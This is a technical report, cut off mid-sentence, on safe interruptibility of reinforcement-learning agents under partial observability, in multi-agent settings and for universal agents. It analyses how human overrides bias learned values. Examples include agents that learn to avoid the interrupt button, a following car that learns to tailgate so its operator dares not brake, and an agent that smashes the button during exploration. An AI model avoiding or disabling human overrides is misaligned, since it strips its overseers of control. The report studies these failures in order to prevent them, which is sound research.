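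By this report's calculation, the example also shows how a fixed point can fail to exist. If the behaviour policy takes A with probability p, A gives an average reward of R(1 − 2p) and B gives R(2p − 1). Both actions lead to the same observation, so these averages alone determine which has the higher value. The action taken more often has the lower average, so an ε-greedy agent that prefers one action collects data that favour the other. No strict preference is therefore consistent with the values it produces, whether the agent uses Q-learning or Sarsa.

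*On the Existence of Fixed Points for Q-Learning and Sarsa* (Perkins and Pendrith, 2002) proves that both algorithms have a fixed point in a POMDP if the agent's action probabilities change continuously with its values. A softmax rule meets this condition because it raises an action's probability smoothly as the action's value rises. In the two-state example, the softmax agent has a fixed point at p = 1/2, where both actions look equally good. The paper does not prove that learning reaches such a point. At this one, the agent earns an average of 0 per step, although R was available.

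Interruptions can create a fixed point where there was none. Suppose an override forces A with probability 0.8. Then p is at least 0.8 under any base policy, so B always looks better and the greedy base policy settles on B. The override keeps moving the agent to the state where B is rewarded, which makes B appear to earn 0.6R per step. Once the override stops, the agent repeats B and earns −R at every step after the first. A developer watching the learning curves would see the interruptions stabilise training, but would not see that the agent had learned a policy that loses reward without them.

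Longer learning targets relieve some of these problems. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan describe two observations that lead to different states that look the same, one of which always gives a reward of 2 and the other nothing. A one-step method gives both observations the same value because it updates them from the same table entry. A method that also uses later rewards can give them different values. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that Q-learning often performs poorly under partial observability, while the multi-step Sarsa(λ) often performs very well. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

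This remedy has a drawback for an agent that people interrupt, because multi-step targets also include the effects of interruptions, as at the checkpoint. A developer who lengthens the target to cope with aliasing may therefore teach the agent to avoid the button. At the fork, a longer target wouldn't even correct the value of "grab", because there are no later rewards to observe.

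## What happens when other agents are interrupted out of sight?

An agent that sees the complete state of the world still lacks information if it can't see the actions of other learners in it. The same action in the same state then brings different rewards depending on what the others did, which depends on whether someone interrupted them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 paper by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui, Hendrikx and Maurer, shows how this breaks safe interruptibility and proves that a simple repair works.

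### Two cars on a narrow road

Adam's car drives ahead of Bob's on an endless road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars use reinforcement learning, with a reward for fast progress and a penalty for driving too close to the car in front. Left alone, they learn to drive fast and keep a large gap. But Adam sometimes takes control and brakes, which slows both cars. He never does this when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision.

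Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 per step for driving fast at a safe distance, 0.8 for driving fast but too close, and 0.2 whenever Adam brakes. If Adam brakes in half the steps in which he has room to, keeping a safe distance earns an average of 0.6 per step, while following too closely earns 0.8. Adam is then afraid to brake even when there is snow on the road, although his brake still works.

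One-step Q-learning doesn't prevent this. It protects Adam's car, which records the braking as its own action. Bob's car records only what it did itself, so the loss from Adam's braking shows up as a lower reward for keeping its distance. Adam's override is part of the environment for Bob's car, like the guard's barrier at the checkpoint. El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that it is not enough for each car's algorithm to be safely interruptible on its own.

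### A definition without an optimal policy

The 2016 definition compares what an agent has learned with the best possible policy. When several agents are learning, the best policy for each depends on the policies of the others, which keep changing. A Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, is not a reliable benchmark either, because learning algorithms often fail to reach one even in simple games.

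El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define the property by how the agents learn. A group of m agents has dynamic safe interruptibility if it meets two conditions for every initiation function and every interruption policy:

- Infinite exploration: some sequence θₜ tends to 1 while the agents still take every action in every state infinitely often.
- Independence from θ: for each agent i, P(Qⁱₜ₊₁ | Q¹ₜ, …, Qᵐₜ, s, a, θ) = P(Qⁱₜ₊₁ | Q¹ₜ, …, Qᵐₜ, s, a).

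The equation holds fixed all the agents' current tables, the state s and the action a. Given these, the probability of any particular change to an agent's table must not depend on θ, which sets how often overrides take effect. The fixed points of learning therefore don't depend on θ either.

The definition doesn't require the agents to reach a fixed point, or any fixed point they reach to be a good one. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that interruptions still change how often agents visit each state, which can push them towards one of several equilibria. A group could therefore satisfy the definition and still settle on a worse equilibrium because of the interruptions. But the definition also applies to algorithms without a convergence proof, so El Mhamdi and colleagues recommend it for agents that use function approximators such as neural networks.

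Optimality may be recoverable in cooperative tasks. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* presents what its authors believe are the first formal guarantees that independent learners converge to a team's best joint behaviour. Like Bob's car, these learners see the state but not each other's actions. Whether such guarantees still hold when agents are interrupted is a separate question.

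### Agents that see every action

A learning rule is neutral if its update does not use θ and each experience it records is independent of θ given the state and all agents' actions and Q-tables. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are neutral, but ordinary Sarsa is not, because each experience it records includes a next action from the behaviour policy.

In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998), Claus and Boutilier distinguished two kinds of learner. A joint action learner sees what every agent does and keeps a table entry for each combination of actions. An independent learner keeps entries only for its own actions, as if it were alone.

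Joint action learners with a neutral rule have dynamic safe interruptibility if they explore enough (Theorem 2). The proof follows the single-agent reasoning, with all the agents' actions in place of one agent's action.

Exploration is harder with more agents. Some combinations of actions occur only if every override fails and every agent explores at the same step. The 2016 schedule based on log t still works. The paper's other schedule sets

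ε = c/n(s)^(1/m) and θ = 1 − c′/n(s)^(1/m),

where n(s) counts the visits to state s. Here the printed proof contains an algebra slip. The chance that all m agents explore shrinks like 1/n, and so does the chance that all m overrides fail. Their product shrinks like 1/n², which is too fast to guarantee infinite exploration, just as it is when a single agent uses 1/n for both. Taking the 2m-th root instead of the m-th repairs the proof, and for one agent it gives back Orseau and Armstrong's square roots. With two agents and c′ = 1, θ then reaches 0.99 only after 100 million visits to a state. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that their schedules cover the worst case, in which operators try to interrupt every agent at every step, and that θ could rise faster in practice.

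### Agents that see only their own actions

For independent learners, a neutral rule is not enough (Theorem 3). The counterexample is a game with one state, in which agents a and b each choose between two actions and both receive the same reward:

| | b₀ | b₁ |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1 | 0 |
| a₁ | 0 | 1 |

El Mhamdi and colleagues say they based their game on Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, but that game has three actions per agent and penalizes some mismatches. The payoffs here match those of Claus and Boutilier's simpler coordination game, except that the reward is 1 instead of 10.

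Both buttons are always down. The overrides force a₀ on agent a and b₁ on agent b, so two interrupted agents never match. Suppose b's table currently favours b₁. Then b plays b₀ only if its override fails and it happens to explore, which has the probability

(1 − θ) ε/2.

This is also the probability that agent a gets a reward of 1 for playing a₀, and so that its entry for a₀ moves towards 1. With ε = 0.1, the probability is 0.05 without interruptions and 0.005 at θ = 0.9. The update therefore depends on θ, which violates the definition.

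The proof stops there, but we can work out where the tables end up. At θ = 0.9, b plays b₁ at least 90% of the time whatever it has learned, so a comes to prefer a₁. Likewise, b comes to prefer b₀. Leaving exploration aside, a's table holds 0.1 for a₀ and 0.9 for a₁. Each agent has learned the right response to the other's override, but their base policies, a₁ and b₀, do not match. If the interruptions stop, both agents earn 0 at every step until their tables have changed. Without interruptions, the independent learners that Claus and Boutilier trained on the coordination game quickly learned to match, reaching each of the two matching pairs in about half of the 100 trials.

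Memory wouldn't solve this problem. At the fork in the previous section, the agent could learn what it needed to know from its own last action. Here, b's override takes effect at random, independently at each step, so a can't tell from its history whether b is about to act freely.

Joint action learners can fail in the same game, even though their tables hold the correct rewards at any θ. To choose an action, such an agent has to predict what the other agent will do. Claus and Boutilier's joint action learners predict this by counting the other agent's past actions. If the count includes forced actions, a expects b₁ about 90% of the time. It then values a₁ at 0.9 and its other action at 0.1, so it chooses a₁, as an independent learner would.

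El Mhamdi and colleagues recognise this gap and say the definition should cover every quantity the policy depends on, including predictions about other agents. In the published version they suggest minimax, which chooses the action with the best worst-case reward and so needs no such predictions. In the matching game, though, this means choosing at random, which earns an average of 0.5 per step instead of 1.

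### Deleting the interrupted steps

The proven fix for independent learners uses a flag, Θₜ, which is set to 1 if an override took effect anywhere in the group during a step. Every agent receives the flag at the end of the step, before any update, and discards the step if Θₜ = 1. With this pruning, a neutral learning rule and enough exploration, independent learners have dynamic safe interruptibility (Theorem 4).

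The flag records whether an override took effect, not whether someone pressed a button. If the button is down but the override fails, Θₜ = 0 and the agents keep the step. In the matching game, they learn only from such steps. At θ = 0.9, both overrides fail in 1% of steps, and in those steps both agents follow their base policies, as they would without interruptions. Bob's car would likewise learn only from steps in which Adam did not brake. It would then get a reward of 1 per step for keeping its distance, and tailgating would no longer give it an advantage.

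Pruning can waste a lot of data. If operators try to interrupt all m agents at every step, the agents keep a fraction (1 − θ)ᵐ of the steps. For ten agents at θ = 0.9, that is one step in ten billion.

The agents also need a way to share the flag. In their closing remarks, El Mhamdi and colleagues write that safe interruptibility may be impossible if agents do not communicate at all, and that cars would need common norms for such signals. Engineers would be wise to send the flag to the learning software and not to the policy, because a recurrent policy that received it as an observation could use it as a cue, which is harmful if its learning target counts interruptions.

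### When deletion introduces a bias

Orseau and Armstrong warned in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias, and pointed to an example in a forum post, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*. In state s₀, action b is worth γ/2. Action a leads to s₁, which leads at random to s₃ or s₄. On average s₁ is worth 1/3, so a is worth γ/3 and b is the better choice.

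Now someone interrupts the agent whenever it enters s₃, and the software deletes the whole episode. Only the episodes that went through s₄ remain. In these, s₁ is worth 2/3, so action a seems to be worth 2γ/3 and the agent switches to it. The switch also makes the agent more likely to reach s₃ and be interrupted.

The example doesn't contradict Theorem 4, because the pruning in that theorem deletes less than the whole episode. Deleting the episode also removes the step from s₁ to s₃ because of where it led, even though that step happened before the interruption. Pruning deletes only the step the agent takes in s₃ under the override. The step into s₃ stays in the data, and s₁ keeps its correct value as long as the override sometimes fails in s₃. El Mhamdi and colleagues show in their appendix that deleting steps by their destination can make a state seem unreachable. Their Lemma 2 rules this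 out for proper overrides, because the flag is independent of the reward and next state given the current state and all the actions.

The proof also assumes that each agent sees the state. It compares the steps an agent keeps from a state with the steps it would have taken from the same state without interruptions. If the agent sees only an observation, the steps it keeps may come from a different mixture of hidden states than they would without interruptions. In the fork example, interruptions happen only at the fork, so pruning deletes the forced detours but keeps the "grab" steps that follow them, nearly all of which take place in R. The value of "grab" therefore remains (1 − θ)/2 instead of 0.5.

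The table compares four ways of treating the data for a one-step Q-learner.

| Deleted data | Value of a in the forum example (correct: γ/3) | Value of "grab" at the fork (correct: 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| none | γ/3 | (1 − θ)/2 |
| interrupted step | γ/3 | (1 − θ)/2 |
| whole episode | 2γ/3 | 0.5 |
| interrupted step and the rest of the episode | γ/3 | 0.5 |

The last method never deletes a step because of what happened later, so it gives the right answer in both cases. But it would fail if operators pressed the button more often on routes that tend to lead to L, because the remaining steps would still contain too many visits to R. Deletion also doesn't solve the problem that arises when an operator reacts to something the agent can't see.

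El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest something similar for neural networks, which may overfit to the states that interruptions push agents into. When the software replays old experience for training, it would favour steps from times when nobody had interrupted the agents for a long while. This would reduce the bias at the fork, but the paper includes no test of the idea.

### Later work

No published work appears to extend the pruning theorem to agents that see only part of the state. The closest follow-up from the same group, *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018), notes that earlier work on safe interruptibility assumed full observability and drops this assumption for a single agent. In the paper's example, an adversary makes a dangerous state look like a safe one, and the operator can interrupt the agent only in the safe state. A greedy agent takes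 its usual action in the dangerous state and gets stuck there.

Åslund and colleagues propose that the agent should never stop exploring, so that it eventually escapes a deceptive observation by chance. The agent then no longer follows the optimal policy with probability 1 in the limit. They leave out belief states because an agent under attack might not be able to trust them. Their method therefore does not correct values learned from a biased mixture of hidden states.

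*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studies a drone with a recurrent policy when a supervisor temporarily takes control. It uses a partially observable version of Langlois and Everitt's model. The interruptions made task variables harder to read from the network's hidden state and increased the risk of a collision after the policy regained control. Three modified architectures handled interruptions better and performed no worse without them. Deleting interrupted steps from the training data would not by itself prevent this kind of failure, because the failure arises in the agent's memory during flight.

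## Does the theorem for a universal agent already cover hidden states?

The theorem covers hidden states only in deterministic environments. It is the last theorem in the 2016 paper, and it drops the Markov assumption. The agent chooses its actions from its whole history, and what it observes next may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the environment can have hidden states.

Orseau and Armstrong proved the theorem for a universal agent, one that learns to act well in every environment of a very large class. They offered it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward.

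### Why AIXI was unsuitable

The best-known universal agent is AIXI, defined by Marcus Hutter. It gives every computable environment (one that a computer program could simulate) a prior probability, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and plans for the highest expected return. No computer could run it exactly. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally on average, but Orseau disproved this in 2010 (recounted in Lattimore and Hutter, 2011, *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*). In some environments AIXI stops exploring, so a false belief about an untried action can last forever. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) reports that a bad enough prior can make a Bayesian agent follow an arbitrarily bad policy, provided the policy yields some reward.

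This disqualifies AIXI even if nobody ever presses the button. Safe interruptibility has to hold for every initiation function, including one that is always 0. In that case it reduces to asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent's shortfall to vanish when nobody interrupts it. AIXI fails even the weak version, in which only the average shortfall has to vanish. Failing this definition doesn't show that AIXI would resist interruption.

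### An agent that works down a list

Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that meets the weak version. It has a numbered list of all computable deterministic environments, in which the same history and action always produce the same observation. At each step the agent finds the first environment on the list that fits its history and follows the best policy for that environment. Now and then it starts an exploration phase and acts at random for log t steps. These phases get longer over time, so they eventually become long enough to try any plan of fixed length.

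In the original design, an exploration phase starts at step t with probability 1/t. Orseau and Armstrong raised this to √(t+1) − √t, or roughly 1/(2√t), to make up for the exploration that interruptions block. Over a million steps, the expected number of phases rises from about 14 to about 1,000, which still take up less than 2% of the time. The original rate would have required θ = 1 − 1/log(log t), which reaches 0.9 only when t has more than 9,500 digits. The new rate allows θ = 1 − 1/log(t+1), which is nearly the same as the log t schedule for MDPs. Orseau and Armstrong also made the agent keep the same model between exploration phases, which simplifies the proof.

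### Why interruptions do not stop it from learning

Theorem 18 states that this agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense. The proof first shows that the agent eventually settles on one model for good. The agent only moves down the list, because an environment that contradicts the history will never fit it again. It can't move past the true environment, which always fits, so it changes models only finitely many times. The final model may still be wrong if it differs from the true environment only in places where the agent's actions never lead.

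The next step is to show that a run of bounded length can expose any wrong model that makes the agent lose reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so those from k steps ahead onwards are worth at most γᵏ/(1 − γ) now. Let H(ε) be the smallest k for which this bound is at most ε. If two deterministic environments give the same observations for H(ε) steps, their values differ by at most ε (Lemma 20).

Write W for the true environment, M for the model, π_W and π_M for their best policies, and V_W(π) for the value of π in W. Suppose the model's policy costs the agent more than ε, so that V_W(π_W) − V_W(π_M) > ε. There are two cases:

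- The model overrates its own policy, with V_M(π_M) more than ε/2 above V_W(π_M). Following π_M then produces an observation that contradicts the model within H(ε/2) steps.
- It does not. Then V_W(π_W) > V_W(π_M) + ε ≥ V_M(π_M) + ε/2 ≥ V_M(π_W) + ε/2, where the last step holds because π_M is the best policy in M. The model underrates π_W, and following π_W exposes it.

A model that predicts a nonexistent treasure belongs to the first case, and a model that omits a real treasure belongs to the second. The 2011 version of this lemma covered only runs of π_W, a minor mistake that Orseau and Armstrong corrected.

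It remains to show that the agent actually carries out such runs. Suppose the settled model's policy fell short on average, however long the agent went on. Then at more than some fixed fraction of steps an exposing run of length τ = H(ε/2) would be available. With |A| actions to choose from, the chance that the agent starts exploring at step k, escapes interruption for τ steps and happens to pick the right actions is, up to a constant, at least

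(1/√k) · (1/log k)^τ · (1/|A|)^τ.

Any fixed power of log k grows more slowly than k^(1/4), so this eventually exceeds a constant times k^(−3/4). The sum of these terms is infinite, so such runs happen infinitely often by the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma, which the MDP proofs also use. Even one such run would contradict the model, which can't happen because the agent has settled on that model for good. So the model's policy can't fall short on average.

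The agent follows that policy except during exploration, which takes up a share of its time that tends to zero (Lemma 21). The printed proof shows only that the probability of a large share tends to zero, which is weaker than the stated convergence with probability 1. Lattimore and Hutter's proof for the original agent closes this gap by checking the share only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on.

The argument gives no useful limit on learning time. Suppose γ = 0.5, there are two actions, the button is always down, and a wrong model loses a tenth of the largest possible value. A run that exposes the error then takes 5 steps. The chance that one begins at step one million is about 1 in 32 billion, compared with 1 in 64,000 without interruptions. At γ = 0.99 the run takes 299 steps, and exploration phases don't reach that length until the step count has 130 digits.

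### What this gives for hidden states

The fork example needs a small change to fit the theorem, because "go" led to L or R by chance. Suppose instead that "go" alternates between L and R, which still look the same. Under frequent interruptions, a memoryless Q-learner still learns to pass every time, which earns 0.5 per episode once the interruptions stop. An agent that remembers its history can count how often it has executed "go", so it can grab in L and pass in R, which earns 0.8 per episode on average.

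Interruptions don't mislead the universal agent about this because, unlike the Q-learner, it doesn't average over L and R. A single wrong prediction rules out a deterministic model, no matter how many forced detours came before, though interruptions can delay the observation that refutes it.

The agent also has no target that takes interruptions into account. It plans as though it will execute every action it chooses, and the override isn't part of any environment on the list. But if the software recorded the proposed action instead of the executed one, the override's random failures would look like chance events in the environment, so no deterministic model would fit.

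So hidden state does not by itself rule out safe interruptibility. The 2016 proof requires only that the agent's list of possible environments be countable and contain the true one, so the list need not be too large for a computer to handle. Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no computable deterministic policy can be even weakly optimal in all computable deterministic environments, since for any such policy there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 exactly when the agent departs from that policy. But they also point out that a computer with a source of random numbers could run their agent on a smaller list, such as all finite deterministic MDPs with rational rewards. Finite deterministic machines with hidden states should work too, because a model that specifies the starting state also specifies every later one.

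### What the agent may still do to the button

A weak guarantee allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as they take up a vanishing fraction of the time. Lattimore and Hutter show why a stronger guarantee is hard to get. An agent might always get a reward of 0.5 for "up", and nothing for "down" unless it holds "down" for long enough, after which "down" gives 1 for ever. In a world where "down" is worthless, a strongly optimal agent has to stop trying long runs of it. It would then miss the reward in a world where one more long run would have been enough. They prove that no deterministic policy can avoid this dilemma under any computable discount function.

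The random phases can also lead the agent to smash the button. If some fixed sequence of actions would smash it, and the agent could carry out this sequence at any time, then by the calculation above the agent will eventually do so with probability 1, even without an incentive. The definition doesn't count this as a failure, because the best policy used for comparison also starts with the broken button. Lattimore and Hutter make the same point about a "hell" state with no way out. Once the agent is there, every policy is equally bad, so its own counts as optimal. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* adds that an asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore all the traps, since they might contain hidden treasure.

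### Why chance breaks the proof

The button signal reaches the agent as part of an observation, so the environment produces it. Suppose a guard tosses a coin at every step and presses the button on heads. Each environment on the list predicts the first n tosses correctly with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Because the list is countable, with probability 1 no environment on it predicts every toss correctly. The agent therefore keeps moving down the list and never settles, so the first step of the proof fails. A camera with one randomly flickering pixel would have the same effect, even if the pixel were unrelated to reward.

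A guard who follows a fixed rule, however complicated, causes no difficulty for Theorem 18 if a program could compute each button press from the history. Random failures of the override are also harmless, because they are not part of the environment. But real sensors are noisy, and people's button presses are not fully predictable. The theorem therefore leaves out most of the situations that make partial observability a practical problem.

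### Universal agents for noisy worlds

Lattimore and Hutter chose deterministic environments for simplicity and listed the stochastic case as an open question. Researchers have since answered it in several ways, but only for agents that nobody interrupts.

BayesExp is a Bayesian agent with added phases in which it seeks as much information as possible. It is weakly optimal in stochastic environments, provided its planning horizon grows more slowly than time, as it does with a constant γ. Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for it over a planning horizon, and then draws again. Leike, Orseau and colleagues proved that its expected shortfall tends to zero, even in partially observable environments. This property, called optimality in mean, neither implies weak optimality nor follows from it.

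Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, achieved the strong version for all computable stochastic environments, again with a bounded planning horizon. Their agent, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Its exploration can therefore fade without ever ending, which is impossible under a deterministic policy. Cohen and colleagues also describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but the 2016 paper they cite leaves that question open.

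| Agent | Environments | Guarantee without interruptions | Guarantee under interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | stochastic | not even weak | excluded by the definition |
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent, as modified in 2016 | deterministic | weak | weak (Theorem 18) |
| BayesExp | stochastic | weak | none known |
| Thompson sampling | stochastic | in mean | none known |
| Inq | stochastic | strong | none known |

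Nobody appears to have extended Theorem 18 to any of the last three. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) covers POMDPs and non-Markov environments, and presents its impossibility result as a generalisation of the 2016 discussion. But shutdown in that paper moves the environment into a state that never gives reward again. Like the guard's barrier, this changes the environment instead of replacing an action.

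An extension looks plausible for Bayesian agents. Such an agent updates its beliefs using the probability of each observation given the action it executed, and how that action was chosen cancels out of Bayes' rule. An override therefore changes which evidence the agent collects but not what it concludes from that evidence, even in a noisy world.

Exploration is the harder part. Inq explores through "expeditions" of m steps, and it completes one only if it decides to continue at each step. Let ρ be its probability of taking a given expedition's next action. Cohen and colleagues show that the sum of ρ^(m+1) over all starting times has a finite expected value, because the agent has only a finite amount to learn, and so ρ must tend to zero. If an override can strike at every step and θ = 1 − 1/log t, the same reasoning bounds only the sum of

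ρ^(m+1) / (log t)^m.

This sum can stay finite even if ρ remains large at rare steps, such as 2, 4, 8 and so on when m is at least 2, but not if ρ remains large at a fixed fraction of all steps. Weak safe interruptibility in stochastic environments therefore seems provable, though no one has written out the proof. The strong version would need a different argument. Raising θ more slowly would not be enough, because as long as θ tends to 1, the sum can stay finite even if ρ remains large at sufficiently rare steps.

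## Does replacing observations with beliefs restore the guarantee?

Replacing observations with beliefs fully restores the guarantee if the agent can reach only a finite number of beliefs and keeps returning to them. If it can reach infinitely many, it has to merge some of them to fit into a table. Interruptions can then affect the learned values again, though often only slightly. Neither result helps an agent if interruptions are counted as losses in its learning target.

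### The filter and the belief MDP

A belief b gives each hidden state x a probability b(x). When the agent executes action a and receives observation o, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief, F(b, a, o), with the probabilities

b′(x′) = Σₓ b(x) P(x′, o | x, a) / P(o | b, a).

Here P(x′, o | x, a) is the probability that the environment moves from x to x′ and returns o. Dividing by the sum of the numerator over all x′ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Engineers call this rule the Bayes filter.

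No policy appears in the formula. Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs and Near Optimality*, likewise define the filter by the belief, the action and the observation alone. The reason becomes clear if one writes out the joint probability of a path of hidden states and a history h:

P(x₀, …, xₜ, h) = P(x₀) · Πₖ π(aₖ | hₖ) P(xₖ₊₁, oₖ | xₖ, aₖ),

where hₖ is the history before step k. The policy sees only the history, so the factor π(aₖ | hₖ) is the same for every hidden path. To get the belief in a state x, one adds up these products over all paths that end in x and divides by the sum over all paths. The policy factors appear in both sums and cancel.

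Interruptions replace π with INTθ(π), which is also a function of the history, so θ, I and the interruption policy cancel as well. The agent learns no more about the hidden state from a forced action than from the same action freely chosen after the same history. This holds only if the decision to override uses only information in the agent's history.

Beliefs can now serve as the states of an MDP. The reward for action a in belief b is the average r(b, a) = Σₓ b(x) r(x, a), and the next belief is F(b, a, o) with probability P(o | b, a). The optimal values satisfy

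Q⋆(b, a) = r(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) maxₐ′ Q⋆(F(b, a, o), a′).

This equation does not contain θ either. Its solution gives an optimal policy for the original POMDP, so the benchmark π⋆ in the 2016 definition can be a function of the belief. By Theorem 7, an agent that knew the model and could solve the equation would be safely interruptible from the start.

At the fork, the filter fully corrects the learned values. The agent knows it is at the fork, so it assigns probability 1/2 to being in L after "go" and probability 0 after "detour". A table with separate entries for these two beliefs ends up with the correct values of "grab" at any θ below 1, as it did when the agent remembered its last action. As in that case, the filter must receive the action the agent executed.

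### A case in which the 2016 theorem applies unchanged

The following derivation is this report's own. Suppose that every episode ends after at most T steps, that there are finitely many actions and observations (with rewards counted as part of the observations), and that each episode draws its hidden starting state from the same distribution, whatever happened in earlier episodes. Let the agent run Q-learning with the history of the current episode as its state. The conditions of Theorem 14 then hold:

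- The process is Markov. After history h and action a, the next observation is o with probability P(o | b, a), where b is the belief that h produces. By the cancellation above, this probability doesn't depend on the policy or on θ. The next state is h with a and o added, or the start of a new episode.
- The state space is finite, and so is the set of possible rewards, which are therefore bounded.
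- The agent can get from any state to any other, once one drops the histories that no policy could produce. Any episode ends within T steps, and in the next one the right actions produce any given history with positive probability.
- The agent explores enough under the 2016 schedules for ε and θ if n(s) counts visits to each history.

Q-learning on histories is therefore safely interruptible in the strong sense, and so is Safe Sarsa, by Theorem 17. The initiation function may depend on anything the agent has seen in the current episode, because the state includes all of it. Earlier episodes contain no information about the current one, so a policy that also depended on them could do no better.

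To derive convergence in finite MDPs from their general theorem, Kara and Yüksel restrict the exploration policy. They note that the standard proof, which the 2016 paper uses, needs only infinitely many visits to each state-action pair. The difference matters here because the behaviour policy never settles into a fixed amount of exploration while θ tends to 1.

The requirement that each episode start fresh is easy to violate. If a robot smashes its button today and nobody repairs the button overnight, tomorrow's episode starts from a different distribution of hidden states, so the same history can have different expected outcomes on different days.

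The table can also be too large to fill in practice. With 4 actions, 10 observations and episodes of 10 steps, there are 40¹⁰ complete histories, or about 10¹⁶. At a million episodes per second, seeing each of them once would take at least 330 years. Interruptions make some histories much rarer, because those histories occur only when every override along the way fails.

Beliefs can shrink this table without loss. If the belief also records how many steps remain, two histories that produce the same belief have the same optimal values and can share an entry. At the fork, two entries cover everything that can happen after the first move.

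### Why long runs need infinitely many entries

Suppose that at every step a robot gets a reading of whether a guard is on duty, and each reading is right 80% of the time. The guard is either there all day or not at all, and the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that the guard is on duty. Each "on duty" reading multiplies the odds by 4, so repeated "on duty" readings raise the belief to 0.8, 0.941, 0.985, 0.996 and so on without end.

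The robot's belief depends only on how many more "on duty" than "off duty" readings it has received, so each "off duty" reading cancels one "on duty" reading. If the guard is there, the difference still grows by 0.6 per step on average. With probability 1, the robot therefore returns to any particular belief only finitely many times, and no table entry receives the infinitely many updates that the theorem requires.

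The problem also remains if the guard comes and goes. Beliefs then stay within a narrower range, but they depend on the order of the readings, and new sequences keep producing new values. Kara and Yüksel note that the space of beliefs is uncountable even when the hidden states, actions and observations are all finite.

Computing a belief also requires the probabilities P(x′, o | x, a), and Q-learning's main attraction is that it works without them. A designer who wants to keep that advantage, or to fit the beliefs into a table, has to approximate the beliefs.

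### Rounding the beliefs

One approach is to divide the space of beliefs into cells and round each belief to its cell, so that all beliefs in a cell share an entry. Kara, Saldi and Yüksel (2021), in *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces*, developed this method for continuous states such as positions and speeds, which an agent also can't revisit exactly. They treat the rounded state as an observation of the true one. Rounding therefore makes a fully observed problem partially observed again, because it aliases the beliefs within each cell.

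Kara and Yüksel apply the method to beliefs. Q-learning on the cells converges under a fixed exploration policy that meets the conditions of their general theorem. In terms of rewards, the resulting policy falls short of the optimal one by at most

2 c_r D / ((1 − γ)² (1 − γc_b)),

where D is the largest distance from a belief to the point that represents its cell. The constant c_r limits how fast the reward changes with the hidden state, and c_b limits how fast the distribution of the next belief changes with the current one. The bound requires γc_b < 1.

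Suppose that in this report's own example, the guard arrives or leaves with probability 0.3 at each step, the sensor is again 80% accurate, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9. A formula that Kara and Yüksel quote gives c_b = 0.88, and c_r is 1. The designer then needs a modest table of about 4,800 cells to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1.

The number rises quickly with the number of hidden states. With ten of them, there are about four trillion beliefs whose probabilities are all multiples of 0.01. The designer must also know the model, because the agent has to run the filter before it can look up the cell.

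Interruptions can affect the values in two ways here. First, a cell's entry is an average over the beliefs inside it, weighted by how often each occurs under the behaviour policy. Second, Kara and Yüksel warn that the filter can't start from an arbitrary belief, and suggest starting it from the long-run distribution of the hidden state under the exploration policy. This distribution changes with θ if the override influences where the agent goes. The bound holds despite both effects because it depends only on the size of the cells.

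### Keeping a window of recent observations

An agent can avoid the filter by treating its last N + 1 observations and N actions as the state. This works if old information stops mattering, a property called filter stability. Two filters that start from different priors and receive the same observations then converge.

The table shows this for the 80% accurate sensor when every reading is "on duty". In one case the hidden state never changes, and in the other it switches with probability 0.3 before each reading.

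| Readings so far | Fixed state, prior 0.5 | Fixed state, prior 0.05 | Switching state, prior 0.5 | Switching state, prior 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.174 | 0.800 | 0.653 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.457 | 0.867 | 0.837 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.771 | 0.880 | 0.874 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.931 | 0.882 | 0.881 |

The two filters differ by less than 0.01 after three readings with the switching state, but they still differ by 0.065 after four readings with the fixed state.

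Kara and Yüksel proved that Q-learning on such windows converges if the exploration policy is fixed, the hidden state settles into a unique long-run distribution, and the agent visits every combination of window and action infinitely often. It converges to the optimal values for an approximate model in which the belief at the start of each window is the long-run distribution of the hidden state under the exploration policy, whatever the agent saw before then.

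The behaviour policy therefore affects the learned values through the prior. Suppose the agent in the fork now stays in L or R for several steps before it chooses, gets an 80% accurate reading of which one it is in at each step, and has a window that holds only these readings. The long-run probability of L is 0.5 without interruptions and 0.05 at θ = 0.9. If every reading points to L, the learned values of "grab" then equal the figures in the table's two fixed-state columns.

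With one reading, an agent trained at θ = 0.9 values "grab" at 0.174 and passing at 0.4, so it passes, although grabbing would be right after a free choice of "go". With two readings that both point to L, it values "grab" at 0.457 and grabs. The interruptions still distort its values but no longer change that decision.

A bound on this distortion follows from a measure of overlap called the Dobrushin coefficient. To compute it for a table of probabilities, take two rows, add up the smaller entry in each column, and find the lowest such sum over all pairs of rows. Let d_T be this number for the hidden state's transitions, using the action that makes it lowest, and d_O the number for the sensor. Each step then multiplies the expected gap between two filters by at most

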